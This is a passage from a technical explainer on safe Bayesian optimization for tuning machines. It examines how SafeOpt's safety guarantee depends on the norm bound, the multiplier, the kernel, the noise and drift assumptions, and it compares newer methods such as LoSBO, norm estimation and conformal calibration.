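A seed can also come from a simulation, but SafeOpt assumes that every seed is safe, so the user should check it on the real machine. With noise of at most 0.1 and h = 0.5, a single reading of 0.6 or more proves that the seed is safe. A reading of 0.55 is inconclusive because the true value could be below 0.5. The check is also a real trial, so it could cause harm if the simulation was wrong.

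Earlier searches can provide seeds for harder tasks. After tuning the drone to fly its circle at 1 m/s, Berkenkamp and colleagues added speed to the model as a context. The algorithm repeatedly chose the highest speed at which it could certify at least one pair of controller settings, then used the new measurements to certify higher speeds. It reached 1.8 m/s, above which the drone would have lagged too far behind its target to stay within the 0.2 m limit. The best settings were less aggressive at higher speeds, so those from the slow flights would have been a poor choice. If the algorithm can't certify any setting for a new context, the search has to stop until an expert supplies one.

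Data from similar machines can help too. The mobile network method finds the antenna whose behaviour correlates most strongly with that of the new one and adds ten of its data points to the new antenna's model. In one illustrated run, these points created three separate safe regions, so the search could explore areas it could not have reached by safe steps from one seed. The model gives the borrowed points less weight than measurements from the new antenna, depending on the correlation. But nobody has yet tested the new antenna in the added regions, and they are safe only if the two antennas behave alike there.

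### Thresholds in benchmark tests

Researchers who test algorithms on known functions can avoid most of these decisions. Fiedler and colleagues evaluated a test function on a fine grid and set the threshold h to the function's mean minus 0.2 standard deviations. If the function's values were normally distributed, this would make about 42% of the settings unsafe. They used the steepest slope on the same grid, plus 10%, as the Lipschitz constant. Each run started from a random safe setting.

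Wang and colleagues also knew each function's maximum when they chose their benchmark thresholds. They used h = 0 for a function with a maximum of 1.03, h = 0.3 for one with a maximum of 3.32, and h = 0.1 for one with a maximum of 1. The tests varied widely in difficulty. An optimizer without safety constraints violated the threshold in about 7% of its trials on the first function, 19% on the second and 63% on the third. None of the safe methods violated it on any function.

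The mobile network study could rescale its safety values only because the simulator had already supplied the best and worst outcomes. The study suggests that an operator could estimate these outcomes from historical network data. If the estimated worst case is too low, a threshold of 0.4 on the rescaled axis allows fewer covered users than the operator intended. For a new machine with no history, calculating the mean or the worst value would require trials across the whole range, including the unsafe settings that the search is supposed to avoid.

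## How the guarantee breaks when its assumptions are wrong

With known test functions, researchers can also deliberately give an algorithm a wrong assumption and count the unsafe trials that follow. Besides a safe seed and a correct Lipschitz constant, SafeOpt's guarantee requires a large enough multiplier β, a valid RKHS norm bound B, a kernel and length scale that suit the function, noise as mild as the model assumes, and a machine that does not change between trials.

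### A multiplier fixed at 2

Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with an RKHS norm of exactly 10. They gave the GP the right kernel, length scale and noise level, and set β to the popular value of 2.

They first checked the confidence bounds without running a search. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and checked whether the interval from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ contained the function at every setting. On average, the interval missed the function at one or more settings in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so the failure rate must have varied greatly between functions.

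They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. Of the million runs, 3.95% contained a safety violation, and on the worst function 28.62% did. Many wrong bounds do no harm, because a wrong bound causes a violation only if it leads the algorithm to certify an unsafe setting as safe and then try it.

The algorithm's Lipschitz constant was valid throughout but could not prevent the violations, because each certification step starts from a lower bound that may already be above the true value.

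The worst function matters because SafeOpt's guarantee covers every function that meets the assumptions, including the one that describes the user's machine. With 10,000 runs, the rate on a single function is accurate to within about one percentage point. If each of the 100 functions had only a few runs, the worst one might look bad by chance.

The theoretical multiplier is B plus a noise term, so it is above 10 for these functions. The theorem can justify β = 2 only if the function's norm is below 2, which also excludes the running example, where the norm is at least 2.

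### Unsafe or stuck

Fiedler and colleagues repeated the test with a multiplier computed from B and the data, at a failure probability of δ = 1%. For B, they used the correct norm of 10, a value that was too low, and one that was too high. They again did 10,000 runs on each of the 100 functions for each value of B.

| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
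|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Computed with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Computed with B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Computed with B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance compares how far the chosen setting is above the safety threshold with how far the best setting is above it. A score of 100% means the search found the best setting in the whole range.

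The guarantee is that each function's violation rate will be at most the 1% that the user asked for. With B = 2.5, the average rate across functions was below this limit, at 0.86%, but the worst function's rate was 13 times the limit. Someone whose machine behaved like that function would face a violation in about one session in seven.

With B set to the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, although the theorem allows up to 10,000. The bounds were therefore wider than necessary for these functions, and the extra width kept nearly a third of the runs from exploring at all. Doubling B raised that share to more than two-thirds.

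A search gets stuck when the lower bound at the seed is too close to the threshold to certify any other setting as safe. Repeating the trial at the seed narrows the interval, but the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so doubling the multiplier requires about four times as many trials. In the running example, a multiplier of 14 required five trials at the seed before the safe set could grow. A multiplier of 28 would require nearly 20, which could be most of the trials available on real hardware.

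Changing δ does little to resolve this trade-off, because δ has only a small effect on the multiplier while B adds to it directly. A search that never leaves its seed is obviously stuck, but a B that is too low may give no sign of trouble until an unsafe trial. A user who responds to stuck searches by lowering B until one makes progress may therefore set it too low.

### The case for a fixed multiplier

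Engineers have used fixed multipliers successfully on real machines. In their survey, Stenger and colleagues list a drone and a rotational drive tuned with β = 2, and a Furuta pendulum tuned with β = 3. They accept that such constants often invalidate the theoretical guarantee, but say the constants may still produce useful "cautious" behaviour. Johanna Menn and Sebastian Trimpe co-wrote both this survey and the critique of fixed multipliers, which similarly concludes that SafeOpt and its relatives behave cautiously in practice but don't enforce hard safety limits.

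Real machines may also be easier than the random test functions. Fiedler and colleagues built these functions from basis functions that tend to give bumpy curves, which seem to be harder for the confidence bounds. They also set the threshold so that a substantial part of the range was unsafe. An engineer tuning a well-understood controller over a narrow range of gains may face much less risk.

The hardware record is too small to establish a low failure rate. If each of the 16 hardware studies with safe exploration had run one session with a 3.95% chance of a violation, there would still be about a 52% chance of seeing no violations at all. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of sessions contain a violation would take about 300 independent sessions in a row without one. The record also includes violations on a racing car, which the team attributed to badly chosen GP parameters.

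The successes show that a fixed multiplier can find better settings within a realistic number of trials. Someone who can tolerate an occasional failure may reasonably prefer it to a theoretical multiplier that often keeps the search from moving beyond its seed. But if one failure would destroy the machine, the successes are weak evidence that the next session will be safe.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

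Computing the multiplier instead of fixing it requires a value for B, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive one from what they know about a machine. They contrast B with the Lipschitz constant, which engineers can sometimes obtain from physics or a detailed simulation.

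There are several exact formulas for the norm, but they don't provide an upper limit that an engineer could use. One type works from the function's values at a finite list of settings. If the vector **f** contains the exact values at these settings and K is the matrix of kernel values among them, then

‖f‖² ≥ **f**ᵀ K⁻¹ **f**

Adding more settings can raise the right-hand side but never lower it, so the data give only a lower bound on the norm. In the running example, an exact value of 0.85 at the seed gives a lower bound of 1.7. The same value is consistent with the machine described earlier whose safety value drops sharply just beyond the seed and whose norm is at least 3.4. Real measurements are noisy, so even the lower bound is uncertain.

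Other formulas compute the norm from the function's frequencies, but an engineer rarely knows how much high-frequency content a safety function has.

Tiny details of a curve can greatly change its norm. In the running example, the curve rises to its peak at gain 0.40 and then falls. Suppose the peak is slightly rounded, so that the curve turns over a range of gains of width w. For the Matérn kernel with s = 0.5 and a length scale of 0.20, the norm is at least 3.5 if w is 0.001 and at least 11 if w is 0.0001. If the peak is a perfectly sharp corner, the norm is infinite.

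These curves differ by less than 0.0004 in safety value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so no realistic number of trials could distinguish them. A Lipschitz constant of 2 is correct for all of them. An engineer could justify that constant from the machine's sensitivity to its gain, but would have no comparable argument for a norm of 3.5 rather than 11.

Guessing very high does not solve the problem, as the test with B = 20 showed. Fiedler and colleagues add that users have no scale for judging whether a guess is high. Many other uses of kernels avoid the problem because their theory requires only that the norm be finite, but SafeOpt needs a numerical value for the norm to compute its bounds.

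*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from the data during the search. Its guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of random functions that the algorithm generates to fit the data. The user no longer has to guess the norm but has to accept this assumption, which the data cannot confirm.

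### The kernel and its length scale

A norm bound is valid only for a particular kernel and length scale. For the Matérn kernel with one adjustable setting, making the length scale c times as long can multiply a function's norm by up to c^(3/2), so a function with norm 10 could have norm 80 under a length scale four times as long. With the squared exponential kernel, a function that has a finite norm at one length scale may not belong to the RKHS of a longer one, in which case no finite value of B would be correct.

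Fiedler and colleagues tested this kind of error by generating functions with a Matérn kernel and giving the GP a length scale four times too long. The paper reports safety violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the average can't be higher than the worst case, yet both appear in the preprint and the journal version. The experiment therefore shows that too long a length scale can cause violations, but it doesn't give a reliable rate.

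In the opposite test, setting the length scale to one-fifth of its correct value made the search perform worse. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance when the length scale was right. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the length scale matters more than the choice between these two kernels. They give no violation rate for the kernel test, so the test does not show that using the wrong kernel is safe.

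*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* found a similar effect in its mobile network simulations. Repeating them with a length scale of 4 widened the certified region, which led to more exploration but also raised the risk of choosing unsafe antenna settings.

Many users of safe methods choose a short length scale and keep it fixed during the search. Stenger and colleagues point out that it isn't always clear how to choose the value for a truly unknown function. Users can estimate it from a simulation or a similar machine, but only if the real machine is about equally sensitive to its settings.

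### Adjusting the model during the run

In ordinary Bayesian optimization, the algorithm usually learns the length scale as it goes, often by maximum likelihood, which picks the length scale that makes the measurements so far most probable. Stenger and colleagues report that ordinary searches can perform well this way even if the user knows little about the function beforehand. In problems with many adjustable numbers, favouring longer length scales has worked well.

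In a safe search, however, all the data come from settings the algorithm has already certified. The function may be smooth there and steep elsewhere. Suppose that in the running example, trials at gains 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 returned exactly 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. These measurements lie on a gently rising line, so their likelihood is about four times as high with a length scale of 1.0 as with 0.20.

With β = 2, the rule that doesn't use a Lipschitz constant certifies gains up to about 0.45 when the length scale is 0.20. When the length scale is 1.0, it certifies gains up to about 0.70, which is inside the unsafe gap. The fitted model describes all three measurements well, and only a trial near or inside the gap would reveal its error. A Lipschitz constant would limit how far one step could go, but each step would still start from lower bounds that depend on the fitted length scale.

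Adjusting β during the run is risky for a related reason. The rate guarantee by Zhang and colleagues uses a multiplier that responds to violations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes the rule as a running total,

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(errₜ − r)

where errₜ is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, r is the violation rate that the algorithm aims for, and η controls the size of each adjustment. A higher total makes the safe set more conservative. With η = 1 and r = 0.1, each safe trial lowers the total by 0.1, and each violation raises it by 0.9.

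A long series of safe trials therefore makes the search take more risk, and only a violation makes it take less. This works when a certain share of unsafe trials is acceptable. But if a crash would destroy the drone, the algorithm would get the information it needs to correct β only after the crash. Trying several values of β before the search starts has the same problem, because those trials also run on the real machine. Fiedler and colleagues therefore insist that a search with a hard safety limit cannot have a tuning phase for β.

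### Noise that the model does not expect

The multiplier also depends on the noise limit R. The usual assumption is that the noise is sub-Gaussian, which means that for every number v, the noise ε satisfies

E[exp(vε)] ≤ exp(v²R²/2)

The guarantee assumes that large errors become rare at least about as quickly as they do under a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and that the same R holds at every setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* lists network delays and measurements from radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as cases that can break this assumption. On real machines, the amount of noise also often depends on the setting.

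Suppose the noise in the running example has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is normally distributed, a reading is at least 0.25 too high about once in 3.5 million trials. If it has the same standard deviation but follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model for data with outliers, this happens about once in 620 trials. A session of 50 trials then has about an 8% chance of at least one such reading.

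One such reading can cause a safety violation. At gain 0.60, a reading 0.25 too high would raise the lower bound from about 0.49 to just over 0.7, and in the original SafeOpt it would stay there. The Lipschitz rule would then certify gains up to about 0.71 as safe, including some that are not.

Even a careful user can underestimate the noise if it varies between settings. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating the noise by repeating a trial at the initial setting before the search begins. But the initial controller is often gentle, and aggressive gains can amplify measurement noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 at the initial setting and 0.15 near the edge of the safe region. With β = 2 and the noise estimate from the initial setting, a lower bound based on one reading near the edge would be above the true value about 25% of the time, compared with 2.3% if the estimate were right.

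Repeated trials at the seed give a reasonable estimate of ordinary noise there, but 20 repeats would probably miss an error that occurs once in several hundred trials. To check the noise at other settings, the user has to run trials there, and the algorithm must first certify those settings as safe using the existing noise estimate. Knowledge of the sensor, such as how often it gives false readings, may be more useful than a few more repeats.

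### A machine that changes between trials

Even if every other assumption is correct, a safety certificate can become outdated. SafeOpt treats a measurement from the first trial as equally valid 50 trials later, but actuators wear out and conditions change.

Suppose wear lowers every safety value in the running example by 0.002 per trial, which is far too small to notice from one trial to the next because of the noise. The gain 0.62 starts with a true safety value of about 0.55 and becomes unsafe after 28 trials. After 50 trials, the edge of the safe region has moved from 0.65 to about 0.59. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so it would keep all the gains that had become unsafe.

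If the user knows a limit c on how far the safety value can fall from one trial to the next, the algorithm can reduce old certificates accordingly. A lower bound from k trials ago certifies a setting x′ only if

lower(x) − ck − L|x − x′| ≥ h

With c = 0.002, a lower bound of 0.80 at the seed initially certifies gains within 0.15 on either side. After 50 trials this distance shrinks to 0.10. After 150 trials the bound certifies only the seed, and soon after that it certifies nothing. The algorithm has to keep repeating trials at settings it has already tested to maintain its safe set, which leaves fewer trials for exploration.

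*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) builds this kind of ageing into a version of SafeOpt called TVSafeOpt. The method adds time as an input to the GP, so that old measurements gradually lose their influence. It recalculates the safe set as time passes, and the set can shrink or become empty. If it becomes empty, the operator has to stop the search or supply another setting that is safe under the new conditions. In a case study with gas compressors, the method maintained safety as conditions changed, with some loss of performance.

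Other methods keep the ordinary GP and discard old data, either continuously or when they detect a change. Stenger and colleagues describe a drone controller tuned this way. These methods don't need a detailed model of the drift, but discarding data also removes the evidence that points in the safe set are safe. The search may then have to start again from its original seed, which the same change may have made unsafe.

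TVSafeOpt needs a limit on how much the function can change in each time step, as well as an RKHS norm bound. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* also models change over time with a kernel and assumes a known norm bound. In such a model, the norm depends on how quickly the function changes with both time and the settings, so a user who expects slow wear may set the bound B too low for a machine that is wearing out quickly. A limit on gradual change also does not protect against a sudden fault, such as a cracked propeller, which can make a safe setting dangerous between one trial and the next.

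## Methods that rest safety on weaker assumptions

No algorithm can foresee a cracked propeller, but many other failures arise because the user must supply a number they cannot know, especially the norm bound B. Newer methods change what the user must supply, and each makes safety depend on a different assumption.

### Computing the multiplier from the trials

The smallest change keeps SafeOpt as it is and replaces the guessed multiplier with one that a computer can evaluate. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt. Its multiplier is

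β = B + (R / τ) √(ln det(I + τ⁻²K) + 2 ln(1/δ))

K holds the kernel values among the settings tried so far, τ is the noise standard deviation that the GP assumes, and R is the noise limit. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gained from the actual trials, so the formula does not need the maximum information gain γ. The formula follows from results in Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 doctoral thesis. The paper also prints a version that counts the determinant term twice, which makes the multiplier larger and more conservative than necessary.

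In the running example, with B = 4, R = τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier is 7.7 after one trial at the seed. If the reading is 0.85, the lower bound is 0.46, below the threshold, so the safe set can't grow yet. After four trials at the seed that average 0.85, the multiplier is 7.9 and the lower bound is 0.65, which is enough to certify gains within about 0.075 of the seed. Four trials spread across the whole range, with a length scale of 0.05, would give a multiplier of 9.3, because each would add new information.

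About half of the 7.9 is B itself, so the formula fixes the computation but still relies on the assumption engineers cannot check. The previous section's results for computed multipliers used this version.

### Safety from a slope limit and a noise limit

Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, removes B from the safety argument altogether. The user supplies a safe seed, a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement error. As in the discussion of false alarms, a reading y at setting x certifies every setting x′ for which

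y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

The GP plays no part in this rule. It only helps the algorithm choose among the settings that the rule has certified.

Suppose a trial at the seed, gain 0.30, returns 0.9, with E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.5. The true value is then at least 0.8, which is 0.3 above the threshold. Since the function can fall by at most 2 per unit of gain, every gain within 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 of the seed is safe, and the safe set runs from 0.15 to 0.45. If the next trial, at 0.45, returns 0.80, the safe set extends by another 0.10, to 0.55.

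The proof takes one line. If x was a safe setting to try and the rule certifies x′, then

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L|x − x′| ≥ y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h

The first inequality uses the slope limit, the second uses the noise limit, and the third is the rule. If both limits hold, it follows by induction that every trial is safe with certainty.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the same argument works under looser conditions. The noise limit can vary between settings or over time, which helps when a machine's readings become noisier at aggressive gains. Any known limit on how far the function can fall over a given distance can also replace L.

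Because the GP no longer affects safety, the user can change its kernel, length scale or multiplier β during a run. A wrong length scale may waste trials, but it cannot cause an unsafe trial as it can in SafeOpt.

However, the rule makes poor use of repeated trials. SafeOpt averages them, so its lower bound approaches the true value, whereas LoSBO uses only the highest reading at each setting. If the user sets E = 0.1 but the actual errors never exceed 0.05, LoSBO's certified value stays at least 0.05 below the true one, no matter how many trials are run.

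### How LoSBO performed

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt in the same series of tests, with 20 trials per run and uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01. Real-β-SafeOpt received the correct norm, kernel and noise limit, and both algorithms received the same valid slope limit. LoSBO chose its trials with β = 2 and used the doubled noise allowance that avoids false alarms.

| Result | Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm | LoSBO |
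|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 0% | 0% |
| Runs that never started exploring | 30.40% | 0.018% |
| Final performance | 82.45% | 90.90% |

LoSBO also did slightly better than SafeOpt with β fixed at 2, which reached 88.75% but violated the constraint in some runs. Fiedler and colleagues' explanation is that a multiplier of 2 is too optimistic for functions with a norm of 10, and this optimism speeds up the search. The optimism is harmless in LoSBO because the multiplier does not affect which trials the algorithm may run.

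The test conditions suited both algorithms. The researchers took the slope limit from the known function and chose each seed so that no unsafe gap separated it from the best setting. LoSBO's zero violations follow from its proof, so they confirm that the program works but not that engineers can supply valid limits. The more informative results are how rarely LoSBO got stuck and how good its final settings were.

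SafeOpt's optimality guarantee doesn't carry over to LoSBO, because the proof requires the same GP bounds to guide the search and enlarge the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly on some functions, although they saw no such case in their experiments.

One possible case is the oversized noise allowance from above, where E = 0.1 but errors never exceed 0.05. At gain 0.62 in the running example, the true value is about 0.55, so readings never exceed about 0.60. Even the highest reading certifies gains only 0.002 beyond 0.62, which is less than the grid spacing of 0.01. The GP's upper bound remains high enough to mark 0.62 as a possible expander, so the algorithm may keep sampling there without certifying any new gains. With correct bounds, SafeOpt would eventually certify the next two gains.

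SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid, which becomes impractical above about three adjustable parameters. With 100 values for each of six gains, the grid would have a trillion points. The variant LoS-GP-UCB needs no grid because its certified region is a set of balls, one around each tested setting and each seed. It searches each ball for the setting with the highest μₙ(x) + β σₙ(x), then tests the best one found. The safety proof is unchanged.

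### Is the slope limit any easier to know?

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* objects that the Lipschitz constant is "likewise typically unknown", and a wrong value can be just as serious. On the far side of the peak in the running example, the true curve falls by 1.8 per unit of gain. Suppose the user sets L = 1.5. At gain 0.60, a reading of 0.69, which is 0.1 above the true value, would certify gains up to 0.66, even though gains just above 0.65 are unsafe.

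Estimating L during the search doesn't solve the problem, because the trials that would reveal a steep region have to be safe already. Setting L very high is safe but slow. With L = 4, the first reading of 0.9 would certify only gains within 0.075 of it, instead of 0.15. A single steep spot also forces a high L across the whole range. This matters for machines like the drone whose performance dropped abruptly when it crashed.

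The case for relying on the slope limit L is still that engineers can support a value for it with evidence about the machine, which they cannot do for B. Fiedler and colleagues, writing for control engineers, say that practitioners have to judge the slope and noise limits case by case. LoSBO is therefore an improvement for users who understand how steeply the machine responds, but it offers little to those who would have to guess L as well.

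### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but compute an upper limit on it in each round. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of copies of the kernel. The measurements determine the weights at the tested settings, and the algorithm draws the remaining weights and positions at random. Because the algorithm constructs these functions, it can compute their norms exactly.

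It then sorts the norms and takes one near the top as B. Suppose the user wants B to be at least the true norm with probability 1 − ν, and wants confidence 1 − κ that the random sample supports this. With ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, 64 functions are enough for the algorithm to discard the largest norm and use the second largest. With 1,000 functions, it could discard more than 70. A neural network also predicts the norm from the data, but the algorithm uses this prediction only to make B larger, and the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

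The safety rule then uses B both to set the multiplier and, through the kernel, to limit how far the function can fall between two settings, so the user doesn't supply L. By the theorem, with confidence 1 − κ, all trials in the run are safe with probability at least (1 − ν)(1 − δ). This is 89% for ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Reaching 99% requires ν and δ of about 0.005 each and about 1,300 random functions. Generating the functions takes computing time but no trials.

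Instead of requiring a known norm, the method assumes, as mentioned in the previous section, that the true norm comes from the same distribution as the norms of these random functions. The user shapes that distribution by choosing the range of the random weights. In one illustration, Tokmak and colleagues use 500 kernel copies and weights between −1 and 1. If the kernel's variance is one, such functions have a typical norm of about 13, ignoring the effect of the data. With weights between −0.1 and 0.1, it would be about 1.3. A user who can't justify a norm therefore has to justify this range, but can at least look at the random functions to see what the assumption implies.

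The method can also use local norms. A function's norm on part of its domain is never larger than its norm on the whole domain, so where the function varies gently, the search can use a smaller B and take longer steps. *PACSBO* (2024), a forerunner of this method, also used local norms. Tokmak and colleagues tested their algorithm in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, and report that it performed better and was safer than SafeOpt with a guessed norm.

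Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm without random functions. They sample the function on finer and finer grids and, on each grid, compute the norm of the smoothest function that passes through all the points. This is the lower bound from the previous section, and it rises towards the true norm as they add points. How quickly it levels off shows how far below the true norm it still is.

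To find the limit, the method fits the curve c − a·dᵇ to the squared norms, where d is the largest gap in the grid. Suppose the squared norms are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75 for gaps of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.025. The distance to 4.0 halves each time the gap halves, so the estimate is c = 4.0, which gives a norm of 2. A companion procedure estimates an upper limit instead. If the function has an infinite norm, like the running example with its perfectly sharp peak, the values keep growing and the user can see that something is wrong.

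Wenzel and colleagues say that earlier norm estimates lacked a reliable method with a solid theoretical basis. Their own method needs a function somewhat smoother than the kernel requires, and it covers Matérn kernels but not the squared exponential kernel. It also needs noise-free samples that can be taken anywhere in the range without risk, which is impossible on a machine being tuned. An engineer could instead estimate the norm of a simulator this way, but would then have to assume that the real machine's norm is no larger.

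### Simulating the noise

The December 2025 paper *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* still requires a known norm but drops the assumption that noise is sub-Gaussian. Instead, the user supplies a noise distribution that a computer can sample from. This distribution may produce frequent outliers or depend on the setting.

In each round, the algorithm draws artificial errors from this distribution and records the size of the largest, e. With one safety function, ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, it draws 71 errors in the first round and 145 in the fiftieth. The multiplier after t trials is

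β = B + (c / τ) √(e₁² + … + eₜ²)

where c lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the settings tried. The formula allows for all the errors combining in the worst possible way, so the noise term grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. In the running example, with normally distributed noise, it would be about 20 after 50 trials. The determinant formula would give about 4 if all 50 trials were at the seed. Users with ordinary noise therefore pay a high price for generality they don't need.

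The theorem guarantees safety for the whole run with probability 1 − ν and confidence 1 − κ. But the noise bound allows a risk of ν in each round, and β depends on the bounds from all the rounds so far. These risks can add up, so ν probably doesn't limit the risk for the whole run.

In a test with outlier-prone noise that grew with the setting, the new algorithm stayed safe and a standard one made unsafe trials. But the standard algorithm used a noise limit of 0.00001, while the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.11 in the middle of the range. The result shows the danger of badly underestimating noise, but it is weaker evidence about cases where the user knows roughly how large the noise is.

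The algorithm also tuned two parameters of a simulated Franka robot arm for 200 trials without a violation. All the experiments used a norm of 1. The test functions had that norm by construction, but for the robot arm it was an assumption.

### Simulating the whole function

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (April 2026) presents a method that needs neither the norm nor L. The user describes plausible safety functions by choosing a set of building-block curves and a probability distribution for their weights, and also supplies a noise distribution.

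The algorithm draws a random curve from this description and adjusts it to fit the data. Suppose a random curve has a value of 0.60 at the seed, the reading there was 0.85, and the simulated noise is 0.03. The adjusted curve must then pass through 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82 at the seed. The algorithm changes the weights as little as possible to achieve this. With smooth building blocks, this change lifts the curve by 0.22 at the seed and by less farther away. The algorithm repeats this process many times and uses the lowest value among the curves at each setting as the lower bound. A setting is in the safe set if this bound is at least h.

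The standard theory requires more curves as the grid gets finer. A grid of 1,000 settings requires 21,338 curves, although only 41 of them touched the upper or lower bound anywhere in the paper's example. The paper therefore uses a newer result to check whether the sample was large enough, based on the number of curves that shape the bounds. This reduced the final sample to 674 curves, with 1,877 drawn in total, and gave tighter bounds over most of the range, which let the search move faster.

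The building blocks can include sudden jumps, which a Lipschitz constant cannot describe. In one demonstration with step-shaped building blocks, the bounds contained a function with many jumps. But the bounds allow for a jump only if the user's description does. If the real machine's response is steeper or more irregular than nearly all the simulated curves, the lower bound can be too high, and the data may not reveal the error. The paper leaves the effect of a wrong description to future work.

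In the test on the real Furuta pendulum, the safety limits were 90 degrees for the rotating arm and 45 degrees for the pendulum. The length scale was short, one-hundredth of the range of each gain, so each trial certified only a small neighbourhood of gains as safe. The pendulum swayed much less with the best gains than with the initial ones.

### Adjusting caution after each error

To keep the share of unsafe trials at or below a target r, online conformal calibration uses the running total Δ from the previous section, which rises after every violation and falls after every safe trial. Zhang and colleagues convert this total into a multiplier with

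β = Φ⁻¹((1 + Δ) / 2)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. A total of 0 or less gives β = 0, and a total of 0.95 gives β = 1.96. At 1 or above, the multiplier is infinite and the algorithm may run trials only at the seeds.

This last rule provides the guarantee. Once the total reaches 1, no further violation can occur until enough trials at the seeds have brought it down again. The total therefore stays below a fixed limit, which in turn limits the number of violations. To make the count come out right for a run of T trials, the update uses a slightly stricter target:

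r′ = (Tr − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η) / (T − 1)

Here Δ₁ is the starting total and η is the size of the adjustments. For 50 trials with r = 0.1, η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, the stricter target is about 0.071. A violation when the total is 0 raises the total to about 1.86, and the next seven trials must be at the seeds. The multiplier then restarts at about 1.5 and falls with every safe trial. After 13 safe trials in all, the multiplier is back to zero, and the algorithm may try a setting whose predicted value only just reaches the threshold. If the prediction is unbiased, such a trial has about a 50% chance of being unsafe.

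The proof requires r′ to be positive, so short runs can't have very strict targets. With the same values of η and Δ₁, a run of 50 trials needs a target above 3%. No choice of η and Δ₁ allows a run of that length to have a target of 2% (one violation in 50 trials) or less.

Because noise could cause the algorithm to miss a violation, Zhang and colleagues count a trial as unsafe if its reading is below h plus an allowance. For 50 trials, a failure probability of 1% and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the allowance is 0.18, so any reading below 0.68 in the running example counts as a violation. The seeds need true values well above this raised threshold. Otherwise noise could produce apparent violations even while the algorithm stays at the seeds, and the proof doesn't account for that.

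The conformal method helped most when SafeOpt's model was wrong. In a simulated test with a length scale three times too long, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded 30% for much of the run, while the conformal method stayed below its 30% target. The conformal method also reached 97.5% of the best possible value after 20 trials, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt after 25. With the correct kernel and a valid norm, SafeOpt reached about 83% with no violations. The conformal method reached 84.5% with a target violation rate of 10%, so allowing violations gained very little in that case.

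Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on film recommendations for ten users and on a simulated chemical reactor with adjustable temperature and acidity. The conformal method met its targets in both. SafeOpt, using a guessed norm of 3, made unsafe film recommendations, and it met the reactor target only when the noise was large enough to make it more cautious.

### Safety relative to an unobserved alternative

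In medicine, "safe" often means no worse than the usual treatment. A patient who gets a new treatment doesn't also get the usual one, so nobody can observe both outcomes. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (July 2026) estimates the missing outcome and then applies the same multiplier update.

The user supplies a tolerance, a target rate and past data on the usual treatment. Part of the data trains a model to predict a patient's outcome under the usual treatment, and the rest shows how far the model's predictions tend to fall short. Suppose the model predicts that the usual drug would have lowered a patient's blood pressure by 10 points, and 99% of past outcomes were no more than 4 points above their predictions. The upper bound on the usual drug's effect for this patient is then 14 points. With a tolerance of 3 points, the new drug counts as safe if it lowers the pressure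 by at least 11.

The bound itself fails in up to 1% of cases, so the algorithm has to aim for fewer observed violations. If the user's target is r and the bound fails with probability c, the new target is

(r − c) / (1 − c)

With r = 5% and c = 1%, this is about 4%. Comparing the new treatment with four alternatives, each with its own 1% risk, would reduce this figure to about 1%. With η = 2 and a starting total of 0, the update would then need more than 140 trials before its stricter target became positive.

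The guarantee relies on weighted exchangeability, the assumption that past patients are comparable to new ones after suitable weighting, rather than on knowledge of the safety function. If patients over 70 are twice as common in the new hospital as in the old one, their past prediction errors count double. The guarantee holds only if the weights are right. A hidden difference between the hospitals would make the bound wrong more often than the user allowed, and in the paper's sensitivity tests, the failure rate grew as the weights got worse.

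In tests with the simulated reactor and film ratings, the method kept violations below the target. Most of the violations it detected were false alarms, because the upper bound made the usual option look better than it was. With a low tolerance, the algorithm often returned to that option, which limited what it could learn. According to the paper, controlling the violation rate alone is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medicine.

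### When a higher dose is never safer

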